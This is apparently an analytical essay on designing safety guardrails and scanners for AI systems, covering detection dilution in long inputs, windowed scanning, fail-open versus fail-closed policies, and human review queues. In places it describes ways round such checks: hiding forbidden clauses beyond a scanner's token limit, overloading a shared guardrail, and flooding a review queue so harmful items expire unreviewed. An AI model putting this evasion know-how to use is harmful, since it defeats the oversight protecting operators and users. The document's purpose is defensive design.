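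For the comparison behind their dilution finding, Chen and colleagues filled inputs with repeated copies of the unsafe text. These inputs were just as long but contained nothing harmless, and detection fell only from 85% to 68%. In a further test of six guardrails on long inputs, they hid everything except the unsafe passage, and detection rose from 48% to 70%.

Dilution can remove most of the benefit of a full scan. With f = 1 and d = 0.25, the formula gives a remaining risk of 0.75%, hardly better than the 0.78% from reading a quarter of the contract with a detection rate of 90%. Dilution would probably push the partial scan's remaining risk above 0.78% too, since its 10,000 tokens are about 7,500 words.

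The averages hide large differences between guardrails. At 256 words, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 84% of the unsafe texts and WildGuard, another openly available guard model, caught 86%, so they would have scored about the same on a test of only short texts. At 32,768 words, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b still caught 69%, while WildGuard caught 0.1%.

Detection also depends on position. In prompts, the guardrails caught more unsafe passages at the beginning or end than in the middle. The gap was 7 percentage points at 256 words and 31 points at about 16,000. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, also found that harmful sentences were easiest to detect at the beginning, but hardest at the end. They gave three general-purpose language models numbered lists of sentences, mostly 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked which sentences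 were toxic, offensive or hateful. As they added harmless sentences, the models missed more of the harmful ones. The models still estimated the number of harmful sentences roughly correctly, even when they picked the wrong ones.

Both studies built their long texts artificially. Ghorbanpour and Fraser joined unrelated sentences, mostly from social media. A forbidden clause that fits naturally into a contract might be easier or harder to find than a rude comment in a random list. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their test with real chats, code and Chinese text as filler. Average detection still fell by 33 to 41 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs.

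Harmless text can also change a guardrail's verdict. Many AI systems fetch documents to help a model answer a question, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested how adding such documents to a guardrail's input affects its judgement of the user's query. Harmless Wikipedia articles made the guardrail more likely to judge content "safe". This corrected some false alarms on safe queries but masked harmful content in other queries.

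*AprielGuard* (2025) introduces a guard model and compares it with others on standard test sets and on 4,326 records of AI agents at work, some as long as 32,000 tokens. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 90% of the unsafe content in the standard tests but only 28% in the agent records. Two older Granite Guardian models still caught 84% and 86% in the agent records, but they also flagged 64% and 83% of the safe records. AprielGuard's rate fell from 89% to 77%. Its developers wrote the agent test themselves, and agent records differ from ordinary prompts in more than length, so these results are weaker evidence about the effect of length than the controlled tests.

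### What it costs to read every window

Reading a long text one window at a time reduces dilution, because an unsafe passage makes up more of a window than of the whole text. Chen and colleagues tried this on six guardrails, flagging the whole input if any window produced a match. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of unsafe inputs caught with the share of flags that are correct. On 32,768-word inputs, using 256-word windows raised the average score from 40 to 78 out of 100. On 256-word inputs, splitting the text into smaller windows slightly lowered the score.

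They also developed a version that first scans the whole input at once and then, if it finds nothing, chooses a window size suited to the length. At the longest length, this version processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single scan.

Scanning more windows also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the document assistant's scanner wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless windows and its errors are independent. A harmless contract passes all 40 windows with probability 0.995⁴⁰, or 82%, so the scanner flags 18% of harmless contracts. Each day it would flag about 360 harmless contracts along with 18 of the 20 harmful ones.

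The table compares the methods for one 40,000-token contract. The two columns on missed violations are calculated as if the scanner recognises every violation it reads, to isolate the effect of choosing windows.

| Windows read | Tokens read | Misses a violation in one window | Misses a violation visible in any of four adjacent windows | Flags a harmless contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
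| First ten | 10,000 | 75% | 73% | 5% |
| Ten at random | 10,000 | 75% | 30% | 5% |
| Every fourth, from a random start | 10,000 | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| All 40 | 40,000 | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Overlapping the windows adds false alarms. If each window overlaps the last by half, a contract takes 79 windows of 1,000 tokens, and the scanner would flag up to 33% of harmless contracts. The true figure should be lower, because neighbouring windows share text and the scanner would often make the same mistake on both.

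A rate of 0.5% may be optimistic. The smaller of the two models in *HaloGuard 1.0* wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts on average across seven test sets, while missing 9.5% of harmful ones. If it wrongly flagged windows at the same rate, it would flag 83% of harmless contracts with 40 independent windows. Ordinary contract language is probably easier to judge than test prompts, so the real rate should be lower, but an operator would need to measure it on actual contracts.

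Chen and colleagues measured how false alarms grow with 256-word windows:

| Windows per input | Harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 39% |
| 128 | 45% |

If each window had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, scanning 128 windows would flag practically every input. The false-alarm rate grew more slowly because most of the windows contained only Wikipedia text that guardrails had already passed, while the 14% came from the labelled safe texts, some of which were written to provoke false alarms. The rise from 14% to 45% over 127 extra windows works out to about 0.4% per window, close to the invented scanner's rate. Unfiltered text would probably trigger more false alarms.

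Smaller windows made this worse. The guardrails flagged 75% of harmless 32,768-word inputs when they used 64-word windows and 35% when they used 512-word windows. In the extreme case of reading one sentence at a time, Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that Meta's Llama 3 recognised 98% of toxic sentences, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. That means it flagged about 30% of the harmless sentences, so a rule that blocked any text with a flagged sentence would block almost every text of 20 sentences or more.

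An operator can make the scanner stricter about what counts as a match. To flag only 1% of harmless contracts, the document assistant's scanner would need a false-alarm rate of 0.025% per window, or one in 4,000, and would then probably miss more violations. Requiring matches in two windows would cut the share of harmless contracts flagged from 18% to under 2%, but the scanner would miss every violation visible in only one window.

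Other methods combine the windows' scores instead of counting matches. The adapted version of kNNGuard averages the two highest scores, so one very suspicious window can outweigh many harmless ones. In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) first analyse how the parts of a text relate, such as whether one passage explains or contrasts with another, then use those relations to combine the parts' scores. They report better detection on long texts and significantly fewer false alarms across several guard models.

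### Why every window is not the whole text

A scanner can read every token of a contract and still miss what the contract reveals. Suppose an employment contract names Maria Jensen on its first page and calls her "the Employee" from then on. A schedule 30,000 tokens later grants the Employee every third Thursday off for multiple sclerosis treatment. The operator's policy forbids health records, which it defines as medical conditions linked to identifiable people.

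No window contains both the name and the medical condition, so each one correctly passes on its own. But the model receives the whole contract and can easily put the two facts together. Overlapping windows would not help, because the facts are too far apart. The formula doesn't cover this case either, because it applies only when the violation is in one place where a scanner could recognise it.

Checking an answer against its source is a similar problem, because a wrong answer may look reasonable until someone compares it with the source. In the kNNGuard tests, the text encoder scored 0.46 to 0.56, close to guessing, even when it read all of the input in 256-token pieces. An encoder that could read the whole text at once did no better, so splitting was not the only problem. The component based on a language model, which read the source and answer together, scored 0.85 on inputs of 257 to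 1,000 tokens once it had suitable stored examples, but only 0.61 on longer inputs.

The scanner could read the windows in pairs. Forty windows make 780 pairs, so it would process 1.56 million tokens to check a 40,000-token contract, and it would still miss anything that takes three windows to recognise. Another method takes less computation: the scanner records every person and medical condition as it reads the windows one by one, then checks whether any of the conditions belong to any of the people. For Maria Jensen's contract, it would also have to record that "the Employee" refers to her. This method works for health records because the operator knows in advance which facts to connect, but it would miss a harmful combination that nobody had listed.

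## What does denying such inputs cost?

If an operator denies every input the scanner cannot finish, no unscanned content reaches the protected system, so a sender gains nothing by exceeding the limit. For example, someone who hides a forbidden clause after token 10,000 of a contract gets a refusal. The clause can reach the document assistant's model only in a text short enough for the scanner to read in full. This protection doesn't depend on where senders place violations, which an operator can't know in advance.

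Suppose again that 1% of the assistant's 2,000 daily contracts, or 20, contain a violation. Scanning the first quarter of each contract catches four or five of the violations if they fall at random places. Denying every contract stops all 20 violations but also blocks 1,980 harmless contracts. The operator therefore refuses about 128 harmless contracts for each violation that the partial scan would have missed.

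### PolicyGuard's case for blocking

PolicyGuard, the guardrail on programmers' prompts, denies a prompt whenever it cannot complete its check, including when the check times out or returns an unreadable reply. Park and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that a leaked password cannot be recalled, while a false block only inconveniences a programmer.

In its main test, PolicyGuard wrongly blocked 17 of 559 harmless prompts, or 3.0%. Seven of these asked how to replace old access keys but contained no key. Five contained realistic but invented values, and three contained Korean words that sound like confidentiality markings. A programmer could probably reword most of them in a minute, so "inconvenience" seems fair. However, the prompts were synthetic, and the rate depends heavily on the scanner. With the same policy file, three other language models wrongly blocked between 1.8% and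 14.7% of harmless prompts. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases in one test set and 10% in another.

All these figures cover content that the scanner read and misjudged. Incomplete checks cause additional blocks, but Park and colleagues do not report how many prompts were lost to timeouts or outages. They do report 93 malformed replies, which allow a rough estimate for one type of incomplete check. If those replies were spread evenly over harmless and sensitive prompts, and the fallback method had not recovered them, PolicyGuard would have blocked about 13% of harmless prompts instead of 3%.

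Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They tested guardrails that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as a refund, given evidence about who authorised it. The test set had 80 lawful requests and 80 forbidden ones. In one run, they asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a review that set out its findings and evidence. No forbidden action went through, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of the forbidden requests. The other 58 failed because its replies were unusable. Only 10 of the 80 lawful requests succeeded.

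When Jing and colleagues forced the replies into a fixed format, the number of lawful requests that succeeded rose to 71, and still no forbidden ones did. So a formatting fault, rather than strictness, had caused most of the earlier failures of lawful requests. But fixing it also exposed some bad decisions. In repeated runs, the same model let through up to six forbidden requests.

A denial rule also makes everyone wait, because the guardrail has to hold each prompt until the scan ends. A shorter timeout reduces the longest waits but causes more refusals. The slowest 5% of PolicyGuard's scans took 2.4 seconds or more, so a 2.4-second timeout would have blocked about 5% of prompts, more than the scanner's false alarms did. A faster scanner shortens the waits and reduces timeouts. The guard models in *RealGuard* (2026) make routine decisions in 27 to 57 milliseconds, but they sort text into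 safety categories and don't apply an organisation's own policy file.

Jing and colleagues warn that people frustrated by repeated false denials may turn a guardrail off or give the agent broader permissions. They did not measure how often this happens. If it does, a false block wastes the programmer's time and also leads to later prompts losing their protection.

### Who bears the loss

The document assistant would refuse 2% of its requests under a denial rule. Those requests all involve contracts and contain 29% of the tokens that users send. A lawyer who uploads only contracts would find the assistant useless, even though someone who asks only about two-page letters would never see a refusal. The average refusal rate doesn't show this difference, so an operator should also calculate the rate for each user group and document type.

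PolicyGuard's argument about inconvenience is weaker here. A programmer can delete a password from a prompt and try again, but the lawyer can't shorten the contract, so the guardrail will refuse it every time. The assistant may also save people the most work on long documents, in which case a count of lost requests understates the loss.

Some of the lawyers will presumably take their contracts elsewhere, perhaps to a personal account with a service that has no guardrail. The operator would record each of these cases as a violation stopped or a harmless request refused, even though a model outside its system had read the whole contract.

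### Downtime, overload and retries

A fail-closed guardrail makes the protected system depend on the scanner. Suppose the assistant's model is up 99.9% of the time and its scanner 99.5%. The assistant can answer only when both are up, which, if they fail independently, is 0.999 × 0.995, or about 99.4% of the time. Over 30 days, downtime rises from 43 minutes to 259. Even if every model outage fell within a scanner outage, downtime would still be 216 minutes. With three such scanners, failing independently and each able to stop a request, the assistant would be down for about eleven and a half hours.

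With one scanner, the extra downtime blocks about 500 requests to the assistant a day on average, a quarter as many as the size limit blocks. These requests come from all users, and most would succeed if resent later the same day.

Retries can make an outage last much longer than the original fault. Suppose the scanner can handle 250 requests a minute and users send 208 a minute during working hours. After a ten-minute outage, users resend the 2,080 requests that failed. The scanner has room for only 42 extra requests a minute, so it needs about 50 minutes to catch up. If queued requests time out, the guardrail blocks them and users resend those too.

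Google Cloud had a problem of this kind in June 2025, when Service Control, a component that checks requests to Google's services, failed. As its systems restarted, they overloaded the infrastructure beneath them, and the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Google said that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits longer after every failed attempt and adds a random interval, so that programs don't all retry at once. Google also promised to make Service Control fail open, according to the incident report that Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduced on its status page.

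Anyone who can exhaust the scanner can cause refusals on purpose. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this to a guardrail that blocked any action it had not finished checking within 30 seconds. The guardrail blocked 34 of a web agent's 55 actions, and the agent completed three of ten tasks instead of five. In a separate test, other agents sharing an overloaded guardrail had to wait about two minutes.

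The claim that a sender gains nothing by exceeding the limit holds for someone who wants to get content through, but not for someone who wants to stop the service. Denying an oversized contract blocks only that request, but a sender who ties up a shared scanner can block everyone else's. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how much scanning each sender may use.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

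Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of its filters, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to have come from a program. The model reads a file listing the traits, called features, that it looks at in each request. To use memory efficiently, Cloudflare had set a limit of 200 features, and the model normally used about 60.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over the limit, according to Cloudflare's same-day post-mortem (2025). This crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles customers' traffic, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so rules that blocked bots would have blocked many real visitors too.

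The scanner's own configuration file exceeded the limit. The visitors' requests were ordinary, so no rule about oversized requests would have prevented the outage. Core traffic began to fail at 11:20 UTC and was largely back by 14:30, though Cloudflare later put the failure at about two hours and ten minutes.

The design also made the fault harder to find and fix. Cloudflare's systems generated a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from programs, also went down. Customers needed it to log in to the dashboard where they change their settings, so most couldn't get in. When the dashboard came back, a backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed it. An operator of a fail-closed guardrail therefore needs a way to reach its controls without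 passing through the guardrail.

After another outage on 5 December, Cloudflare (2025) promised to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical components. If a configuration file was corrupt or too large, the software would return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from later that month, concedes that the network should not have dropped traffic by default when the bot module failed.

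By May 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a more detailed policy. A component that can't read its new configuration keeps using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no working version is available, the component fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management would now fail open.

That seems right for bot scores, because letting traffic through unscored for an hour admits some unwanted programs, while refusing it for that long takes customers' sites offline. The same reasoning could favour blocking in PolicyGuard's case, where a single prompt can leak a password. Failing stale helps either kind of guardrail when an update goes wrong, but it can't help with an over-limit contract, because no earlier version of the scanner has scanned the contract either.

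A backup scanner can also reduce refusals during outages. If the document assistant had two scanners that were each up 99.5% of the time, failed independently and could each do the whole job, its downtime would fall from 259 minutes a month to 44. This reduction depends heavily on the scanners failing independently. Cloudflare had two versions of its proxy in service, but both received the same bad file.

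### Making refusals tolerable

An operator can avoid most refusals for length by giving the scanner and the protected system the same limit. Cloudflare was doing this when the December outage began. Its firewall had been holding up to 128 KB of each request's body for scanning. To protect more customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, Cloudflare started raising this to 1 MB, the default limit in applications built with Next.js, a popular website framework.

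An internal testing tool didn't support the larger size, so engineers turned it off. Turning it off triggered an old bug in the older proxy. For about 25 minutes, the bug affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) cites such urgent work against a vulnerability as an example of trading reliability for security.

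The document assistant's operator could set both input limits to 40,000 tokens, raising the scanner's from 10,000 and lowering the model's from 200,000. The scanner would then process all of today's traffic in full, and nobody could send the model anything longer. The operator would pay for 28% more scanning and would have to check how well the scanner detects violations in texts that long.

If the limits stay different, users should know the scanner's limit before they prepare an upload. Few people can estimate 10,000 tokens, so the limit should be given as "about 7,500 words, or 15 pages". The upload page can also count the tokens before sending anything. Publishing the limit is safer if the scanner denies inputs it can't fully scan than if it allows partial scans, because with partial scans, people who know the limit can hide something beyond it.

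A refusal should also make clear whether the scanner found a violation or could not finish. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses the same problem in automatic checks on AI agents' work. When a check fails, either the work is wrong or the checker is broken, and the two cases can look identical but need opposite responses. With a generic "request blocked" message, the lawyer may search a harmless contract for a forbidden clause, and a program may keep resending a file that is too large to scan.

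| Reason for the refusal | What the sender can do | Should software retry automatically? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input is too long | Shorten it or split it | No |
| The scanner cannot decode the file | Send a copy that is undamaged and has no password | No |
| The scanner is down or too slow | Wait and send it again | Yes, with growing, randomised delays |
| The scanner found a violation | Remove the passage or dispute the result | No |

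Standard HTTP status codes already distinguish two of these reasons. Code 413 means the content is too large, and 503 means the service is temporarily unavailable. If an operator returns the same code for every refusal, the client can't tell from the code which reason applies.

Some systems also need exceptions for actions that are dangerous to refuse. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a guardrail for robots controlled by language models. The guardrail rejects ordinary commands whenever a check fails, gives a reason code, and may ask for clarification. However, a separate policy can authorise a small set of emergency actions in advance, including stopping, releasing a dangerous force and calling for human help.

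For the document assistant, the most practical remedy is to let users resubmit a contract in parts. Five parts of 8,000 tokens would each fit within the scanner's limit, with room for a question. This works when one part contains the answer, as with "Does this contract restrict where I can work afterwards?" The user may have to ask the question five times, though. Splitting the contract works badly when the answer depends on two distant passages, such as a cap on damages and the definition of "damages". Two clauses at random places would fall into different parts about 80% of the time. The model might then answer confidently without the definition, and the user might not notice.

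The parts also have to stay in separate conversations. If the user pastes them all into one, a guardrail that scans the whole conversation would refuse the second part, because the first part would be sent again with it and bring the total to over 16,000 tokens. A guardrail that scans only the newest message would accept all five parts, and the model would receive the entire contract, including combinations such as Maria Jensen's name and her medical treatment.

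## When can human review handle them?

Someone who read all of Maria Jensen's contract could easily connect her name with her medical treatment, but people have a limited scanning budget too. A 40,000-token contract is about 30,000 words, which takes two hours to read at 250 words a minute. The document assistant receives 2,000 contracts a day, so reading them all would take 4,000 hours. If each reviewer is busy for 80% of an eight-hour day, the operator would need 625 reviewers. Each user would also wait at least two hours for an answer, by which time they could have read the contract themselves.

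At six minutes per contract, the work falls to 200 hours a day, which 32 reviewers can do. But in six minutes a person reads about 1,500 words, or 5% of the contract, so the review is another partial scan, and the scanner has already read 25%. Skimming helps, because a reviewer can go straight to the schedules or search for a word, but an approval after six minutes doesn't mean anyone has read the whole contract.

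| What reviewers read | Reading time | Hours per day | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every contract in full | 2 hours per contract | 4,000 | 625 |
| The 30,000 tokens that the scanner did not read | 90 minutes per contract | 3,000 | 469 |
| About 1,500 words of each contract | 6 minutes per contract | 200 | 32 |
| Only the windows that a full scan flags | 3 minutes per window | 21 | 4 |

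Reviewers use their time best when the scanner checks every window first and they read only the windows it flags. If the scanner wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless windows, it will flag about 420 windows a day, 18 of them correctly, and four reviewers can read them all. They could then release most of the 360 harmless contracts that the scanner would otherwise block. They wouldn't find anything the scanner misses, such as two harmful contracts a day or the combination of facts in Maria Jensen's contract.

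Reading in full is practical only when over-limit inputs are rare, since one reviewer can finish about three contracts a day.

### How waiting times grow

Having enough reviewers for the average day isn't sufficient, because contracts don't arrive evenly. Suppose items arrive at random and one reviewer handles ten an hour on average. In the simplest queueing model, where review times also vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision is

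1 / (μ − λ) hours

where μ is the number of items the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over two hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 minutes | Almost none |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 14% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 37% |
| 10 | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 an hour quadruples the average time. A reviewer with nothing to do for ten minutes can't save that time for when five contracts arrive together. A busier reviewer has fewer quiet periods for clearing a backlog.

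A team that shares one queue copes better, because a contract waits only if everyone is busy. If the assistant's contracts all arrive within eight working hours, the team receives 250 an hour. With 26 reviewers, the same model gives an average wait of about five minutes before someone starts reading. With 24, the team falls ten contracts further behind every hour. A team of 32 can therefore keep up with six people absent, but not with eight.

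The model also leaves out nights and weekends. A contract uploaded on Friday evening waits until Monday unless someone is on duty.

### When an item has waited too long

A review queue needs a time limit and a rule for inputs still unreviewed when it expires. For those inputs, the queue only postpones the choice between allowing and denying them. If 250 contracts arrive each hour and the operator's 20 reviewers can handle only 200, then in the long run 50 contracts an hour will reach the limit, whether it is an hour or a week.

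If the operator allows expired items through, senders can get around the guardrail. Suppose the 32 reviewers work in order of arrival and the limit is two hours. They can handle 640 contracts in that time, so a sender who uploads 700 long, harmless documents and then a harmful one can expect the harmful one to expire unread. If the operator denies expired items instead, the same uploads cause other users' items to be refused. A cap on how many items each sender may have in the queue reduces both problems.

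A refusal after two hours is worse for the user than an immediate one. The operator can avoid most late refusals by estimating the wait, which is roughly the number of items in the queue divided by the number the team handles per hour. If the estimate is over the limit, the guardrail can refuse new items straight away.

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the software ends the process, which amounts to a denial.

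### Which inputs to send to reviewers

Social media platforms have long had more content than their reviewers can read. In spring 2023, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer, according to figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Platforms typically use software to score each post for harmfulness and send those with mid-range scores to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed cut-offs for this range are inefficient, partly because they don't change with how busy the reviewers are.

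In the model, the software can detect a post's type, such as text or video, but not whether the post is harmful. It provisionally keeps or removes the post and decides whether to queue it for review. A reviewer who reaches the post sees how harmful it is and reverses the decision if it was wrong. Until it is reversed, a wrong decision does harm in every period of the post's lifetime, the time during which people would view it.

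Their policy sends a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the expected harm per period from relying on the software's decision, ℓ is the post's lifetime, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The weight β balances the benefit of a review against the delay that one more post causes for the rest. It equals 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime.

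Suppose half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, and wrongly keeping a post is as bad as wrongly removing one. For text, the software can only guess, so r is 0.5. For videos, it can remove them all and be wrong 5% of the time, so r is 0.05. One of Lykouris and Weng's simulations uses lifetimes of 10,000 periods for text and 1,000 for videos. With those values, the policy would send a text post to review if no more than 35 other text posts were waiting, but would send a video only if no other videos were waiting.

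Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its regret, the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of an idealised planner who knows arrivals and staffing in advance. They show that sending every post to reviewers, or none, can make regret grow in proportion to the longest lifetime. Their policy's regret grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so making lifetimes 100 times longer would raise the upper bound only about tenfold. They also prove that no deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth. In a simulation where staffing switched between nine reviewers and two, their policy performed almost as well as the planner, while methods that ignored the queue did much worse.

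Only part of this applies to the document assistant. A post causes harm gradually, so a late review still prevents some of it. The assistant's model reads a whole contract at once, and no later review can undo that. The operator therefore has to hold the contract until someone has reviewed it, and the user has to wait. But the central idea, that a longer queue should require a stronger reason for adding to it, still applies.

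*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) assigns a numerical penalty to that delay. Its system either returns a language model's answer to a question or sends the question to an expert. It consults the expert only if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the combined penalties for the review and for holding up later questions. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert could finish a review in 35% of rounds.

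With those costs, their formula implies the system should never consult the expert about an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right. The cut-off would be 75% if reviews were immediate, and a longer queue would lower it below 69%. When the queue is full, the system returns the model's answer without review, which amounts to allowing it. That may be acceptable for the exam questions in these experiments, but a guardrail's operator can choose to deny the input instead.

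The system also needs an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Saketos and colleagues had models answer each question 20 times and counted how often the answers agreed. On a set of medical exam questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another. A rule that treated the agreement score as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best method, which learned from the experts' decisions how reliable each score was.

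Reviewers should get the cases where they improve most on the machine, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026). If reviewers can take 10% of cases, the best policy gives them the 10% where their expected accuracy exceeds the machine's by the most. These need not be the hardest or most suspicious cases. A person might easily read a contract in a format that the scanner can't open, although they should open it on an isolated computer. But if a contract is password-protected and the sender doesn't supply the password, the reviewer can't read it either, so sending it to review only delays the refusal.

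Reviewers also differ in skill and working hours. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) assigned suspected fraud cases to nine simulated analysts, each with a separate workload limit. Their method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. They advise against training the software to specialise in the cases it will keep, because when too few people are available it must also decide the cases it normally passes to them, and specialising would make it weakest on those.

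Choosing cases by expected benefit can also keep the operator from learning about some types of content, because it learns only from the items that someone reviews. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which software sends posts to human reviewers according to its current estimates and never sends a video. With no data on videos, it treats them as harmless and keeps them all, although 95% are harmful. Their remedy reserves one priority place in the review queue for a post of a type on which the software has too little data.

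The assistant's operator could likewise have one reviewer read three randomly chosen contracts in full each day. If 1% of contracts contain a violation, the reviewer would read 750 contracts in a year and find only about seven with violations. But the reviewer would also check text that the scanner never reads.

### How well reviewers catch problems

Lykouris and Weng, like Saketos and colleagues, assume in their models that reviewers are always right. Evidence from Claude Code suggests that people who approve one request after another can miss most of the dangerous ones.

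When auto mode is off, Claude Code asks its user before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's engineers reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many routine requests. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe. Similarly, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the document assistant's contracts.

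A better test is to plant a request that the reviewer should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

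Anthropic ran this study on its own product to support a change to the default setting. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and the requests interrupted other work. People whose job is to review contracts might do much better. If they did only as well as these testers, they would catch about three of the 20 harmful contracts a day, fewer than the four or five that the partial scan catches. The operator could measure how many its reviewers catch by planting contracts with known violations in the queue.

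Reviewers may also think harder about one substantial question than about dozens of small ones. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of its individual requests. Closer review may not explain the whole difference, because some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted.

Long shifts cause mistakes too. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. They simulate reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. In one example it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. Their system accounts for workload by giving the AI more cases as the reviewer tires. They report better accuracy than earlier methods, though only with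 simulated reviewers. A guardrail can't return a contract to a scanner that couldn't finish it, so when a reviewer tires, the operator would have to find a fresh one or else deny or allow the contract.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's result without checking it, is a particular danger after a partial scan. A reviewer who sees "no match" at the top of a contract may relax, even though the scanner covered only the first quarter. With six minutes for the review, they might then look at a few familiar clauses near the beginning, which the scanner has already checked.

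Published data on content moderation give little indication of how often human reviewers are wrong. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a platform's moderation decisions to independent dispute bodies. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Davies (2026) reported for Euronews that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026.

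However, the 52% is not an error rate for reviewers, because people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong, and the original decision may have come from software, a person or both. The Act also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission, but those figures cover only the scanners. An operator who relies on human review should also measure the reviewers' error rate.

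### What reviewers should see

A person reviewing a contract should first see which parts the scanner hasn't checked. For the document assistant, the screen could show "tokens 10,001 to 40,000: not scanned" and open the contract at token 10,001. It should also show the range of the earlier result, "no match in tokens 1 to 10,000", so that the reviewer doesn't take it as applying to the whole contract. If the scanner found a match, the reviewer needs the passage, the text around it and the rule it may break.

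The reviewer also needs to know what the system would do with the contract. A hidden instruction to email the text elsewhere could leak the contract if the assistant can send email, but may do nothing if the assistant will only answer a question for the person who uploaded it. The user's question also helps the reviewer, because it shows which parts of the contract matter to the answer.

If the scanner has listed the people and medical conditions in Maria Jensen's contract, the reviewer can go straight to the two relevant pages and find the problem within six minutes.

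Reviewers should probably read any explanation from the sender last. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it received the agent's messages and tool results. The tests involved software, but a persuasive covering note could plausibly mislead a human reviewer too.

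The reviewer should be able to answer "I could not tell" as well as "approve" or "refuse". Otherwise, a reviewer who runs out of time has to guess. The record of the decision should show which parts the reviewer read.

### Confidentiality and reviewers' welfare

The operator's policy keeps health records away from the model, but anyone who reviews Maria Jensen's contract learns about her illness. Hiding her name from the reviewer would protect her privacy, but it would also hide the link between her and the illness, which is what makes the passage a violation.

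A lawyer may have no right to show a client's contract to the operator's staff. The assistant should ask the user before it queues a contract for human review, and let them withdraw it instead. An organisation that runs the assistant for its own employees can choose reviewers who already have access to such documents, but a public service usually can't.

The work can also harm reviewers. Reading contracts all day is mostly tedious, but reviewers for a guardrail that looks for violence or sexual abuse see a concentrated stream of such material. They need breaks, variety and the right to stop, which leave less time for review. If the assistant's reviewers spent five hours a day on the queue instead of 6.4, the operator would need 40 of them instead of 32, even if each contract still took six minutes.

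## When is it reasonable to allow them?

The usual argument for failing open is that most inputs that a scanner can't finish scanning are harmless, a fault in an auxiliary check shouldn't stop the main service, and other defences remain when the check fails. Google appears to have reasoned this way when it let its Agent Platform skip Model Armor during an outage. Google Cloud describes the integration as "built for high availability during connection failures". The argument is fairly good for outages but much weaker for inputs that exceed the scanner's limits.

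### Why an outage differs from an over-limit input

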